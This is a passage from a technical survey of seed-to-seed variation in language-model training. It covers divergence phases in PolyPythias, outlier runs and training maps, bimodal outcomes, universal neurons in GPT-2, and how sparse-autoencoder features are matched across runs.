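where the sum covers all tokens in the vocabulary. The result is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over 4,662 tokens of text and over pairs of runs, for five seeds at each PolyPythias size. They found four phases:

- Up to about step 16, the models give almost equal probability to every token, as they did before training, so they resemble one another.
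- Between steps 16 and 256, they become much more alike. They are learning how common each token is, and they predict common tokens whatever the context.
- Between steps 256 and 2,000, they move apart quickly as they start to use the context.
- From about step 2,000, they slowly become more alike again. Larger models do this faster. The smallest hardly do it at all, and finish about as far apart as they began.

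The third phase is surprising because every model's predictions are improving throughout. At step 256, all the models make much the same predictions from token frequencies. They then begin to use context in different ways, so each can get closer to the true distribution of text while moving away from the others. A researcher who compares two seeds at step 1,000 therefore does so while their predictions are diverging, even though kappa is near its highest point.

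The two measures can conflict in other ways. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that two untrained models make almost identical predictions, but the tiny differences between their probabilities are random, so the correlation is near zero. Two models that both rely on token frequencies can have a correlation near one even if one is much more confident than the other.

Agreement between seeds also depends on the kind of word. Predictions of frequent tokens and of function words such as "the" became fairly consistent across seeds. For rare tokens, the models ended training further apart than they began, and the same happened for some nouns even in the 410M models. A component that handles determiners may therefore be more likely to recur across seeds than one that handles rare names, though similar predictions do not guarantee similar components.

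In-context learning improves as the fourth phase starts, and Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may help to stabilise training. But the learning rate also peaks at about that time, so timing alone can't establish the cause. They acknowledge that the learning rate's initial rise may have affected the pattern.

They repeated the comparison on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and found broadly the same phases. In the MultiBERTs they could see only the last two phases, because there are no checkpoints between the start of training and step 20,000.

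### Two outliers in fifty runs

Fehlauer and colleagues used five seeds, including seed 3, which is an outlier run at 410M. Four of the ten pairwise comparisons at that size therefore include an outlier. If seed 3 differs more from the other four runs than they do from each other, the normal 410M runs agree more closely than the published average implies.

Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's final accuracy with the average for its model size, using the four tests on which all their models beat chance. They counted a run as an outlier if it was more than two standard deviations from that average on any of these tests. Of the fifty runs, only seeds 3 and 4 at 410M were outliers. They were also the only two runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the error during training.

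KL divergence picks out the same two runs. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) uses it to compare the final predictions of the nine extra 410M seeds, and seeds 3 and 4 are much further from the other seven than those seven are from one another. This comparison doesn't require known correct answers, so it can find an unusual run even when there is no suitable test.

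The two-standard-deviation rule works badly with few runs, because a bad run increases the standard deviation used to judge it. With five seeds, no run can be more than two standard deviations from the mean, however poor its score. With ten, the rule can catch one bad run but not two equally bad ones, since each would be at most two standard deviations below the mean. Comparing each run's distance from the median with the typical distance of the other runs avoids most of this problem.

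It is also hard to say how common such runs are. Two of the ten 410M runs were outliers, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. None of the 40 runs at smaller sizes was an outlier. If outliers were equally likely at every size, both would fall in the 410M group about 4% of the time, so their both being there is some evidence that the larger models are less stable.

### Training maps

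Final scores can show that a run went wrong, but not when. To find out when, van der Wal and colleagues used training maps, a method from *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023). They first calculated 14 statistics of the weights at every checkpoint. These include the average size of the weights, how much they vary, and their singular values, which measure how strongly a weight matrix stretches its input in different directions.

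Van der Wal and colleagues then fitted a hidden Markov model to these numbers. In this kind of model, a process moves between a small number of unobserved states, each of which tends to produce certain measurements. Fitting estimates which measurements are typical of each state and how likely each move between states is. They chose five states, numbered 0 to 4, and assigned each checkpoint the state that best explained its statistics. The sequence of states across a run's checkpoints is called its training map.

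Nearly all runs went through the five states in order. The table shows the average step at which they moved from one to the next, with the variation between seeds:

| Model size | State 0 to 1 | State 1 to 2 | State 2 to 3 | State 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31M | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
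| 70M | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160M | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410M, without seeds 3 and 4 | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

These figures come from van der Wal and colleagues' published table. Their text gives much earlier times, with the first three moves all complete by about step 10,000. Anyone citing the results should use the table.

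Below 410M, the seeds agree closely. At 410M, the timing of the first three moves varies by more than 20,000 steps, even without the two outliers. Eight runs with normal final scores therefore trained in noticeably different ways, and van der Wal and colleagues do not establish why.

The two outlier runs entered state 2 early and never made the usual move to state 3, during which the weights become smaller and less varied. They went to state 4 instead, as their largest singular values rose. Later, when the variation in their singular values collapsed, they fell back to an earlier state and their accuracy dropped sharply. Their maps had departed from the usual sequence of states long before their test scores fell.

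Van der Wal and colleagues fitted the model to complete runs, so they recognised where a run went wrong only in hindsight. They also tried to predict each run's final score from the number of checkpoints it spent in each state. The prediction became reliable only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, or 84% of training. Stopping a failing run that late would save little computing.

With the whole run available, the regression predicted the 410M scores almost perfectly (R² = 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit), but most of the variation it explained came from one very bad run. The predicted scores, in standard deviations from the mean, were −2.80 for seed 4, −0.57 for seed 3, and between 0.29 and 0.49 for the other eight. At the other sizes, R² ranged from 0.03 to 0.75. With only ten runs per size and up to four independent counts, random numbers would give about 0.44 on average. Training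 maps are good at separating the two broken runs from the rest, but there is little evidence that they can rank the normal ones. Van der Wal and colleagues could also separate the outliers with maps fitted to most of the smaller sizes.

### When results fall into two clusters

An outlier is a rare run that differs from a large normal group, but sometimes there is no single normal group. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters with few runs in between. Some runs had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, and others had not.

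In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct English rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and a rule based on word order alone. On test sentences where the two rules give different answers, a model scores 100% if it follows the correct rule and 0% if it follows the other. With 80 seeds per setup, most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%, while three-layer models clustered around 70%.

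An average hides this difference. If 56 of the 80 six-layer models scored 100% and the other 24 scored 0%, their average would be 70%, the same as for the three-layer models. But each six-layer model would have learned one of the rules, while the three-layer models would apply neither consistently. A researcher who looked in a six-layer model for a circuit that gets 70% right would not find one.

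The scoring method could create such clusters. If an answer counts as correct only when every digit is right, a small improvement on each digit can produce a large jump in the score. Zhao and colleagues also measured the model's loss on its worst digit, a measure that changes smoothly, and the clusters remained.

They also found clusters in a larger pretrained model. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, and trained it further in 80 separate runs. One-tenth of the new training data came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Some runs stayed near 0% accuracy on the exam because they never learned to answer in the required format. The rest scored at least 25%, the level expected from random guessing among four options. The clusters were also visible in the loss on the exam, and a statistical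 test rejected the hypothesis that the distribution had a single peak (p < 0.001).

The distribution of training loss across the same 80 runs had one smooth peak, so a run with a normal loss curve can still belong to the group that never learned the task. But the 80 runs all started with the same lower layers, so this experiment can't show how often complete training runs would divide in the same way. The addition and grammar models trained from scratch, but on artificial data.

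The suites in common use are too small to rule out such clusters. If 80% of runs learn an ability, all five seeds in a suite will learn it about a third of the time, and the failures will go unnoticed. In a suite of ten, a minority cluster of one or two runs is hard to distinguish from outliers. The distinction matters because a failed run with a loss spike may be the result of a numerical problem, while a run that learned another rule is a normal result of the training recipe and may contain an equally orderly mechanism.

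### Checking a run before looking inside it

A researcher should therefore check that a run is typical before interpreting its internals. They should look first at the training loss, since it takes only minutes to spot a spike or a final value far from those of runs with other seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues have published the logs of all their runs. The researcher should then compare final scores and predictions across seeds, which would have identified seeds 3 and 4 without knowing what happened during training.

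Those checks cover general ability, so the researcher also needs to test the behaviour that the circuit or feature is supposed to explain, by running the same prompts through the model from every seed and plotting each result separately. If the results form one group, a run near the middle is a sensible place to begin. If they form two, it is better to study one run from each and look for a component that only the successful runs have. With few seeds, an ablation is needed to support any such difference, because two small groups of runs will differ in many ways by chance.

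*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) shows why results from individual runs are worth reporting. It studies a period in training when models do worse than chance on sentences with a repeated name. Across nine PolyPythias runs at 160M parameters, accuracy at the lowest point averaged 27.7%, but it was 14.7% in one run and 36.3% in another. Replacing the second occurrence of the repeated name with a different name shifted the model towards the right answer in all nine runs, though the shift was more than twice as large in some as in others. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported across seeds, but its size in one run is a poor guide to its size in the others. Three of the runs changed only the data order and three changed only the starting weights, so the result does not depend on varying both together.

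When a run fails these checks, the researcher has to decide whether to leave it out. *Establishing a Scale* omits seeds 3 and 4 from one of its figures and explains why. Omitting them is reasonable for a claim about successful 410M runs, but it would be misleading for a claim about what the recipe produces, since two of the ten runs at that size failed these checks. The omitted runs can still help test an explanation. If a circuit is supposed to be responsible for an ability that seed 4 has lost, the circuit should weaken or disappear in seed 4's checkpoints at about the same time as the ability.

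## Finding neurons that recur across seeds

Once a researcher has a set of runs that behave normally, they can compare the runs' parts. Neurons are a convenient place to begin because each one produces a single number per token. If neurons in two runs are active on the same tokens, they probably respond to the same thing. Gurnee and colleagues used this idea to search the Stanford GPT-2 models. They called a neuron universal if, on average, it matched neurons in four other runs much better than a random baseline, and found that between 1% and 5% of neurons qualified.

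### The matching procedure

The five runs at each model size go by the letters a to e. Gurnee and colleagues scored every neuron in run a as follows:

1. Run the same 100 million tokens through all five models and measure each neuron's activation on each token.
2. Calculate the correlation between the neuron in model a and every neuron in every layer of model b. Keep the highest value.
3. Replace each layer of model b with a randomly rotated version, calculate the correlations again, and keep the highest of these.
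4. Subtract the rotated value from the original one.
5. Do the same for models c, d and e, and average the four differences.

The average is the neuron's excess correlation. For neuron *i* in model a,

excess correlation(*i*) = ¼ Σₘ [ maxⱼ ρ(*i*, *j*) − maxᵣ ρ(*i*, *r*) ]

where *m* stands for each of the four sister models, *j* for each neuron in that model, *r* for each value in its rotated layers, and ρ for the Pearson correlation. This correlation is 1 when two sets of activations rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship. It ignores scale, so a neuron that is always twice as active as its counterpart still matches perfectly.

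GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 neurons, so comparing two copies involves almost 9.7 billion pairs. Storing all the activations from both copies would take about 79 terabytes at four bytes each. (Gurnee and colleagues give 36 petabytes, which does not fit these numbers.) Gurnee and colleagues avoided storing the activations by keeping running totals. The correlation of two neurons with activations *x* and *y* over *n* tokens depends only on the sums of *x*, *y*, *x*², *y*² and *xy*, so they could discard each activation after adding it to the totals.

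The text came from the test portion of the Pile, cut into passages of 512 tokens. The Stanford models were trained on OpenWebText, so some of the Pile text, such as medical abstracts, probably resembled their training data less than it resembled Pythia's.

### Why the baseline is a rotated layer

The highest of 98,304 correlations will be well above zero even if the neuron has no real counterpart, so a researcher needs to know how high it would be in that case. A correlation of 0.5 could be impressive for one neuron and ordinary for another. For example, if many neurons in a model are more active on computer code than on prose, any neuron with the same preference will correlate with a lot of them, whatever else it responds to.

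To make the baseline, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each layer's activations by a square matrix of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. This produces as many values as the layer has neurons, but each is a random weighted sum of all the layer's neurons, not the activation of a single one. With thousands of neurons, the multiplication is close to a rotation, and the sums together contain the same information as the neurons.

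Subtracting the best mixture removes the part of the match that comes from having many candidates or from broad properties of the text. A large remainder means that an individual neuron in the sister model performs the function. Individual neurons can have their own functions because a layer applies its activation function to each neuron separately, which distinguishes them from other directions in the layer. The residual stream has no such step, and its coordinates are arbitrary.

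However, the mixtures are random rather than chosen to match the neuron. Even if the excess correlation is near zero, the sister model may still contain the information, since another combination of its neurons might reproduce the signal closely.

### A worked example

Suppose a neuron in model a responds to commas, and its activations on six tokens are 3, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 0. A neuron in model b has activations of 2, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1 on the same tokens. The sum of their products is 10, and the correlation works out at 0.89. Over the full text, the comma neuron might have these results:

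| | Model b | Model c | Model d | Model e | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best matching neuron | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Best match in rotated layers | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Difference | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The neuron's excess correlation is 0.66, above the threshold of 0.5 that Gurnee and colleagues used, so it counts as universal. A neuron whose best matches averaged 0.61 and whose rotated matches averaged 0.37 would not count, because its excess correlation would be only 0.24.

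Averaging over the sister models can hide a missing counterpart. A neuron with differences of 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.05 averages 0.58 and counts as universal, although one model has nothing like it. Another with differences of 0.63, 0.58, 0.60 and 0.08 averages 0.47 and fails, despite good matches in three models. Such cases seem uncommon. In GPT-2 Medium, a neuron's best match in the most similar sister model was on average only 0.049 higher than its best match in the least similar one, though the gap was 0.105 for universal neurons.

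### How many neurons recur

| Model | Neurons | Share with excess correlation above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 36,864 | 4.16% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 98,304 | 1.23% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% |

For GPT-2 Medium, Gurnee and colleagues also give a count of 1,253 neurons, which is 1.27% of the total, while the reported share of 1.23% would be about 1,209. They do not explain the mismatch, but it is too small to affect their conclusions.

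The threshold matters far more. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principled value separates universal neurons from the rest, so 0.5 is a convention. In a later analysis of GPT-2 Small, lowering the threshold to 0.4 roughly doubled the share of universal neurons, and raising it to 0.6 more than halved the share. The journal version of the Gurnee paper plots the share for every threshold, which is better than reporting a single percentage.

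The number of universal neurons can also differ from the number of shared functions, because the procedure finds the best match for each neuron in model a separately, and several neurons can have the same counterpart in model b. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicates, including 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. If one run has five neurons for the word "an" and another has one, the share of universal neurons will depend partly on which run is model a.

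Gurnee and colleagues were surprised by this duplication, since one neuron with larger output weights could apparently have the same effect. When they compared weights, they found very few exact copies, which they think fits better with two of the possible explanations. The neurons may share a common feature while each also responds to different rare ones, or they may make partly independent errors that cancel when the model adds their outputs. The other possibilities are that training penalises large weights, which may favour spreading a function over several neurons, and that some duplicates are left over from an earlier stage of training.

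A universal neuron's counterparts usually occur at a similar depth in the other runs. Gurnee and colleagues therefore suggest comparing only nearby layers in larger models to reduce computation. In a 24-layer model, comparing each layer with the same layer and its immediate neighbours would leave 70 of the 576 layer pairs, or about 12%. However, a neuron whose counterpart was more than one layer away would appear to have none.

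### The gap between GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium

GPT-2 Small has more than three times GPT-2 Medium's share of universal neurons. One possible explanation Gurnee and colleagues consider is that larger models have fewer universal neurons. They point to earlier work in which larger models also had fewer neurons that could be explained well in plain language.

Size alone is unlikely to explain GPT-2 Small's higher share of recurring neurons, because Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and neurons but almost the same share as GPT-2 Medium. The two smaller models differ in their training text, how they represent position, and their use of dropout, which randomly zeroes some values during training. GPT-2 Small also has more neurons with similar weights than either of the other models, so duplicates may account for some of its higher share.

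Gurnee and colleagues do not settle the question. PolyPythias allows a better-controlled test because it has ten runs at each of several model sizes, all using the same training recipe.

### How universal neurons differ from the rest

Gurnee and colleagues compared universal neurons with the other neurons in the same layer. Universal neurons tend to have a large negative constant *b*, which is added to the neuron's weighted input. The total is therefore usually below zero, leaving the neuron mostly inactive, but occasionally it is very large. The other neurons' totals typically follow something close to a bell curve.

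Universal neurons also tend to have larger weights. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons are important. Training penalises large weights, so weights should stay large only where this improves the model's predictions enough to offset the penalty.

A neuron that responds to a single feature would be expected to activate rarely but strongly. Gurnee and colleagues had predicted that universal neurons would each respond to a single feature. In earlier experiments with toy models, the features that most reduced the loss were the ones that had their own neurons. Models trained on the same text should have the same important features, and therefore similar neurons dedicated to them.

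They also argue from probability. Suppose there are 1,000 features and each neuron represents a random subset of them. There are only 1,000 possible neurons that represent one feature, but about 166 million that represent three. A run with 100,000 neurons would almost certainly contain a given one-feature neuron but not a given three-feature one.

However, part of the difference may come from using excess correlation as the measure. A mixture of thousands of neurons is unlikely to match the rare peaks of one neuron, so rarely active neurons will tend to have low baselines. A neuron that responds to a broad property of the text will have a higher baseline, which leaves less room for excess correlation even if it has a close counterpart.

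### Families of universal neurons

After inspecting many universal neurons by hand, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests for them. Each test divides the tokens into two groups, such as those that contain a digit and those that do not, and measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation disappears within the groups:

score = 1 − (*average variance within the groups* / *total variance*)

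The average is weighted by the size of each group. If a neuron's activation has a total variance of 1.8, and the variance falls to 0.36 once digits and other tokens are separate, the score is 0.8. The distinction then explains 80% of the variation. These are the main families they describe:

| Family | What the neuron responds to | Usual location |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | A particular word or piece of a word | First two layers |
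| Alphabet, a kind of unigram neuron | One letter, and more weakly, tokens that begin with it | First two layers |
| Previous-token | The preceding token, for example one with a comma | Layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | How far into the text the token is | Layers 0 to 2 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms and other grammatical properties | Throughout the model |
| Semantic and context | A topic, place or type of text, such as Canada or medical abstracts | No location given |

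Unigram neurons are the most common family. Apparent duplicates sometimes differ. One may respond to "an" only as a separate word, while another also responds to it at the start of "anagram". Alphabet neurons cover 18 of the 26 letters. Position and unigram neurons are slightly puzzling, because the model already receives a vector for each token and position before the first layer. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that unigram neurons add information about tokens that doesn't fit in these initial vectors.

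The tests are better at finding some families than others. A program can label every token that follows a comma, but there is no complete list of the topics a neuron might respond to, so many semantic neurons probably remain unclassified. Gurnee and colleagues do not give the share of universal neurons in each family. They also do not report how many other neurons would pass the same tests, so their finding that universal neurons are usually interpretable does not show how much more interpretable they are than the rest.

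### Roles read from the weights

Gurnee and colleagues also used neurons' output weights to estimate the neurons' effects on the model's predictions. Before a GPT-type model produces probabilities, it gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the matrix that produces these scores gives an estimate of which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. The estimate leaves out any effect that passes through later layers, so it is most accurate for neurons near the end of the model.

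Almost all the universal neurons in GPT-2 Medium's later layers belong to one of three types. Prediction neurons, as Gurnee and colleagues call them, raise the scores of a small, related set of tokens, such as numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. Suppression neurons lower the scores of such a set, for example tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. Partition neurons affect most of the vocabulary. One, for example, raises the scores of all tokens that begin with a space and lowers the scores of the rest.

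Suppression neurons are most often active when the next token does belong to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons respond when such a token is plausible but uncertain. A model often has several prediction and suppression neurons for the same set, and together they may give a better estimate of the probability that the next token belongs to that set than any one of them.

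The researchers also examined every neuron in all five GPT-2 Medium runs without matching neurons between runs. In each run, prediction neurons become more common from about halfway through the layers, then the balance shifts suddenly towards suppression neurons near the end. They found largely the same pattern in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These roles are therefore arranged similarly across seeds, even though most individual neurons have no close counterpart. This result does not depend on the 0.5 threshold.

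#### Changing the model's confidence

One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium has very large weights but almost no direct effect on which token scores highest. It appears to work through layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size just before the model calculates the scores. The neuron adds a large component in a direction that has little effect on the scores. After rescaling, everything else in the stream is smaller, so the scores are closer together.

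Suppose two tokens have scores of 3 and 1, which give probabilities of 88% and 12%. If the neuron's output causes the rescaling to halve both scores, the probabilities become 73% and 27%. The first token is still the more likely one, but the prediction is less certain. Such a neuron increases the entropy of the prediction, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible tokens.

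To test this, Gurnee and colleagues set the neuron's activation to various fixed values and compared the results with those for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher values increased the entropy, as predicted. Higher values for a neuron in the previous layer with nearly opposite output weights reduced it. The researchers caution that raising the first neuron's activation sometimes lowered entropy too, so the full mechanism may be more complicated.

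#### Switching off attention heads

An attention head's attention weights must sum to one, so it cannot ignore every token. Instead, heads often put nearly all their attention on the marker at the beginning of the text. In the median head of GPT-2 Medium, the vector copied from this marker is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens. A head that attends mostly to the marker therefore adds very little to the residual stream and is effectively switched off.

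Some neurons control how much a later head attends to the marker. Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons whose output weights would increase this attention. They removed one such neuron's contribution from the input to a head in the next layer, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Attention to the marker fell, and the head's output grew. They show five more examples, including neurons that reduce attention to the marker.

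These interventions on entropy and attention used run a of GPT-2 Medium, except for a second pair of entropy neurons, which came from run a of GPT-2 Small. They support the neurons' proposed roles in those runs but do not establish that every seed produces such neurons. Establishing that would require searching the other four runs for neurons with the same weight patterns and repeating the interventions there.

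### Following universal neurons through training

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* follows the five Stanford GPT-2 Small runs through part of their training. The researchers compared them at steps 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000, using 5 million tokens of text and again taking run a as the reference. The table gives the share of neurons that were universal at each checkpoint, for three different thresholds:

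| Checkpoint | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| Step 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| Step 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The share rises at every threshold, mostly between the first two checkpoints. The researchers conclude that universal neurons emerge early and then increase steadily. But the first checkpoint comes a quarter of the way through the 400,000-step runs, and by then the share at the 0.5 threshold had reached 83% of its value at step 300,000. The study therefore doesn't show when universal neurons first appear, or whether they appear gradually or all at once. The Stanford suite has many earlier checkpoints that could be used to find out.

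The percentages are also not directly comparable with the 4.16% found by Gurnee and colleagues, who averaged each neuron's excess correlation over four sister runs and then applied the threshold. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* applies the threshold to each sister run separately and then averages the four percentages. The neuron in the earlier example, with differences of 0.63, 0.58, 0.60 and 0.08, fails the averaged test but passes three of the four separate tests.

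Separate scoring probably gives a higher percentage. At step 300,000, about 5.6% of neurons have values between 0.4 and 0.5, and only 3.3% have values between 0.5 and 0.6. Because more neurons are just below the 0.5 threshold than just above it, variation between sister runs will move more neurons above the threshold than below it. So the difference between 5.71% and 4.16% isn't evidence that universal neurons became rarer in the last quarter of training. The studies also used different amounts of text, which matters for rarely active neurons. A neuron that responds once in every million tokens would have about 100 strong activations in the Gurnee sample and only five in the smaller one.

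#### How long universal neurons last

More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one, compared with about one in 18 if neurons became universal at random at each checkpoint. The researchers could track each neuron by its number because the checkpoints came from the same run. The last two layers kept over 90% of their universal neurons, and the layers just before the middle kept the fewest.

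There is still a fair amount of turnover. Even if 90% of the universal neurons at step 100,000 lasted until step 200,000, they would make up only 4.27 of the 5.56 percentage points at the later step. Nearly a quarter of the universal neurons at step 200,000 would then be new, or almost a third if 80% lasted. Some of these neurons may have changed very little, since a rise in excess correlation from 0.49 to 0.51 is enough to cross the threshold. Plotting each neuron's excess correlation at the two checkpoints would separate small movements from real changes of function.

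The study uses the same public runs and reference run as Gurnee and colleagues, and much the same method. It extends their result to earlier checkpoints, but it can't show whether other runs would give a similar share. All four comparisons involve run a, so any peculiarity of that run would affect every percentage in the table. Repeating the analysis with each run in turn as the reference would be an easy check for this, and the PolyPythias seeds would provide new runs.

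### Does the model depend on universal neurons?

To test whether universal neurons matter more than others, the same researchers set neurons' outputs to zero and measured the change in the model's loss and predictions. They report a large change from removing the universal neurons but very little from removing "all non-universal neurons". They conclude that the universal neurons are central to what the model has learned.

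Taken literally, the second result would be very surprising. About 95% of the neurons in GPT-2 Small are non-universal, so removing them all would leave few neurons in every feed-forward block. The predictions could stay almost the same only if nearly all the removed neurons were unnecessary.

Another possibility is that the control was only a sample of the non-universal neurons. The methods section refers to "control (non-universal) neurons", and the paper does not say how many there were. If the sample was the same size as the set of universal neurons, the result is believable but more modest. It would mean that a typical universal neuron has a larger effect than a typical other neuron, but it would not show that the model can do without the other 95%.

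A fair comparison would also need control neurons from the same layers, with weights of similar size and similar activation frequencies. Universal neurons tend to have larger weights, so removing them should do more damage whether or not other runs have similar neurons. The layer matters because removing universal neurons from the first layer had by far the largest effect. Everything later in the model depends on that layer, and unigram neurons are common there.

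The choice of zero as the replacement value could also matter. Zero is close to the normal output of a neuron that is usually inactive, but a neuron that is always somewhat active may never output zero in normal use, so setting it to zero may disrupt the later layers. Replacing each neuron's output with its average would avoid some of this problem.

Ablating only a few neurons can understate their importance. Gurnee and colleagues warn that removing one neuron may have little effect if similar neurons do the same job or if another neuron usually cancels its output. To test whether a model depends on its previous-token neurons, a researcher would do better to remove the whole family and compare the effect with that of removing an equal number of matched neurons.

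### What a low percentage means

If only 1% to 5% of neurons have close counterparts, separately trained models may have little in common internally, or they may share a great deal but divide it among their neurons differently.

Suppose model a has a neuron that responds only to commas, while each neuron in a group in model b responds equally to *k* unrelated features, including commas. The correlation between the comma neuron and any neuron in that group would be about 1/√*k*, which is 0.71 for two features, 0.5 for four and 0.25 for sixteen. With a baseline of 0.2, a neuron that combined four features would have an excess correlation of 0.3, well below the threshold. But the right combination of neurons in model b could reproduce the comma signal exactly. The share of universal neurons is therefore closer to a minimum for what the runs have in common than to an estimate of it.

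Some evidence suggests that sharing of this kind is widespread. Prediction and suppression neurons were common in the same layers in all five GPT-2 Medium runs, even though that analysis covered mostly neurons without close counterparts. Gurnee and colleagues also noticed that in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-160M, neurons that are active very often tend to have input and output weights pointing in nearly opposite directions. All three models therefore contain this type of neuron, but the neurons have low excess correlations, so individual ones don't match across runs.

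*Polymorphism Is Rotation* reports related evidence from nine runs of Pythia-70M. After two runs were aligned with a single rotation, fitted to a batch of activations, a dictionary of features learned from one run could reconstruct the other's activations almost as well as it reconstructed those of its own run. But this result is about the residual stream, where the weights can absorb a rotation without changing the model's outputs, so it does not establish that neurons in feed-forward layers differ only by a rotation.

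Other findings point to real differences. Runs of the same model disagree on many individual test questions, and their predictions for rare words become less similar during training. Gurnee and colleagues describe earlier research, mostly on vision models, as mixed. Some studies found very little similarity between separately trained networks, while others found that the networks used the same overall set of directions but divided it differently among their neurons.

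In their preprint, Gurnee and colleagues called the low percentage further evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for analysing most of a network's behaviour, but they left that sentence out of the journal version. The data show that looking for a one-to-one counterpart will fail for most neurons, but they do not establish how much of the underlying computation is shared.

One could use linear regression to predict each neuron in model a from all the neurons in a layer of model b, then test the prediction on held-out text. If a neuron has no good single match but the regression predicts it well, model b has the same information spread over several neurons. If the regression fails too, model b either lacks the information in that layer or represents it in a way that a weighted sum can't recover. The same regression on an untrained copy of model b would be a necessary baseline,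 because thousands of neurons can predict simple properties of the text, such as which token is present, even before training.

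## Comparing learned features across seeds and checkpoints

Two runs can share a function even when no neuron in one closely matches a neuron in the other, because each run may spread the function over several neurons. Researchers therefore also compare features, which they usually find with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. SAE training starts from random weights, so it has its own random seed. If a feature from one run seems missing from another, the cause may be the model's seed or the SAE's seed. Most studies have varied only the SAE's seed.

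### How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary

An SAE takes an activation vector *h* from one place in a model, such as the residual stream after a given layer. Its encoder gives every feature *i* in the dictionary an activation *zᵢ*, which is zero for most features. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction *dᵢ* by that activation and adds the results to a constant vector *b*. This produces a reconstruction of *h*:

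*ĥ* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + ... + *b*

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + α Σᵢ *zᵢ*

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum, called an L1 penalty, grows with the total activation and so favours reconstructions that use few features. The constant α sets the balance between the two.

Suppose *h* is (3, 4), *b* is zero, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can reconstruct *h* exactly by giving the first two features activations of 3 and 4, or by giving the third an activation of 5. With α = 0.1, the loss is 0.7 with two features and 0.5 with one, so training favours the single feature.

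Many recent SAEs are TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty. They keep the *k* largest activations for each token and set the rest to zero. In either type, the dictionary usually has far more features than *h* has entries. For example, *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used 24,576 features for the 768-entry vectors of Pythia-160M.

The usual measure of reconstruction quality is explained variance. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for one that is as accurate as always predicting the average activation, and negative for one that is less accurate than that.

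### Matching two dictionaries

The order of the features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one SAE has no special connection to feature 12 in another. To find counterparts in two SAEs trained on the same model, researchers compare directions by their cosine similarity:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The cosine similarity of two feature directions is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Most studies count two features as a match if their similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Random directions rarely meet this threshold, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions they are nearly always close to right angles.

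Here is a small example with three features in each dictionary:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

If we match each feature in A to its nearest neighbour in B, A1 and A2 both match B1, and two of the three features pass the threshold. One-to-one assignment uses each feature only once and chooses the pairs with the highest total similarity. It pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 1.95. Only the first pair passes the threshold, so the share of matched features falls from two-thirds to one-third.

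The Hungarian algorithm efficiently finds the best assignment between the features of two dictionaries, even when there are too many possible pairings to check one by one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used it twice, once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same counterpart both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

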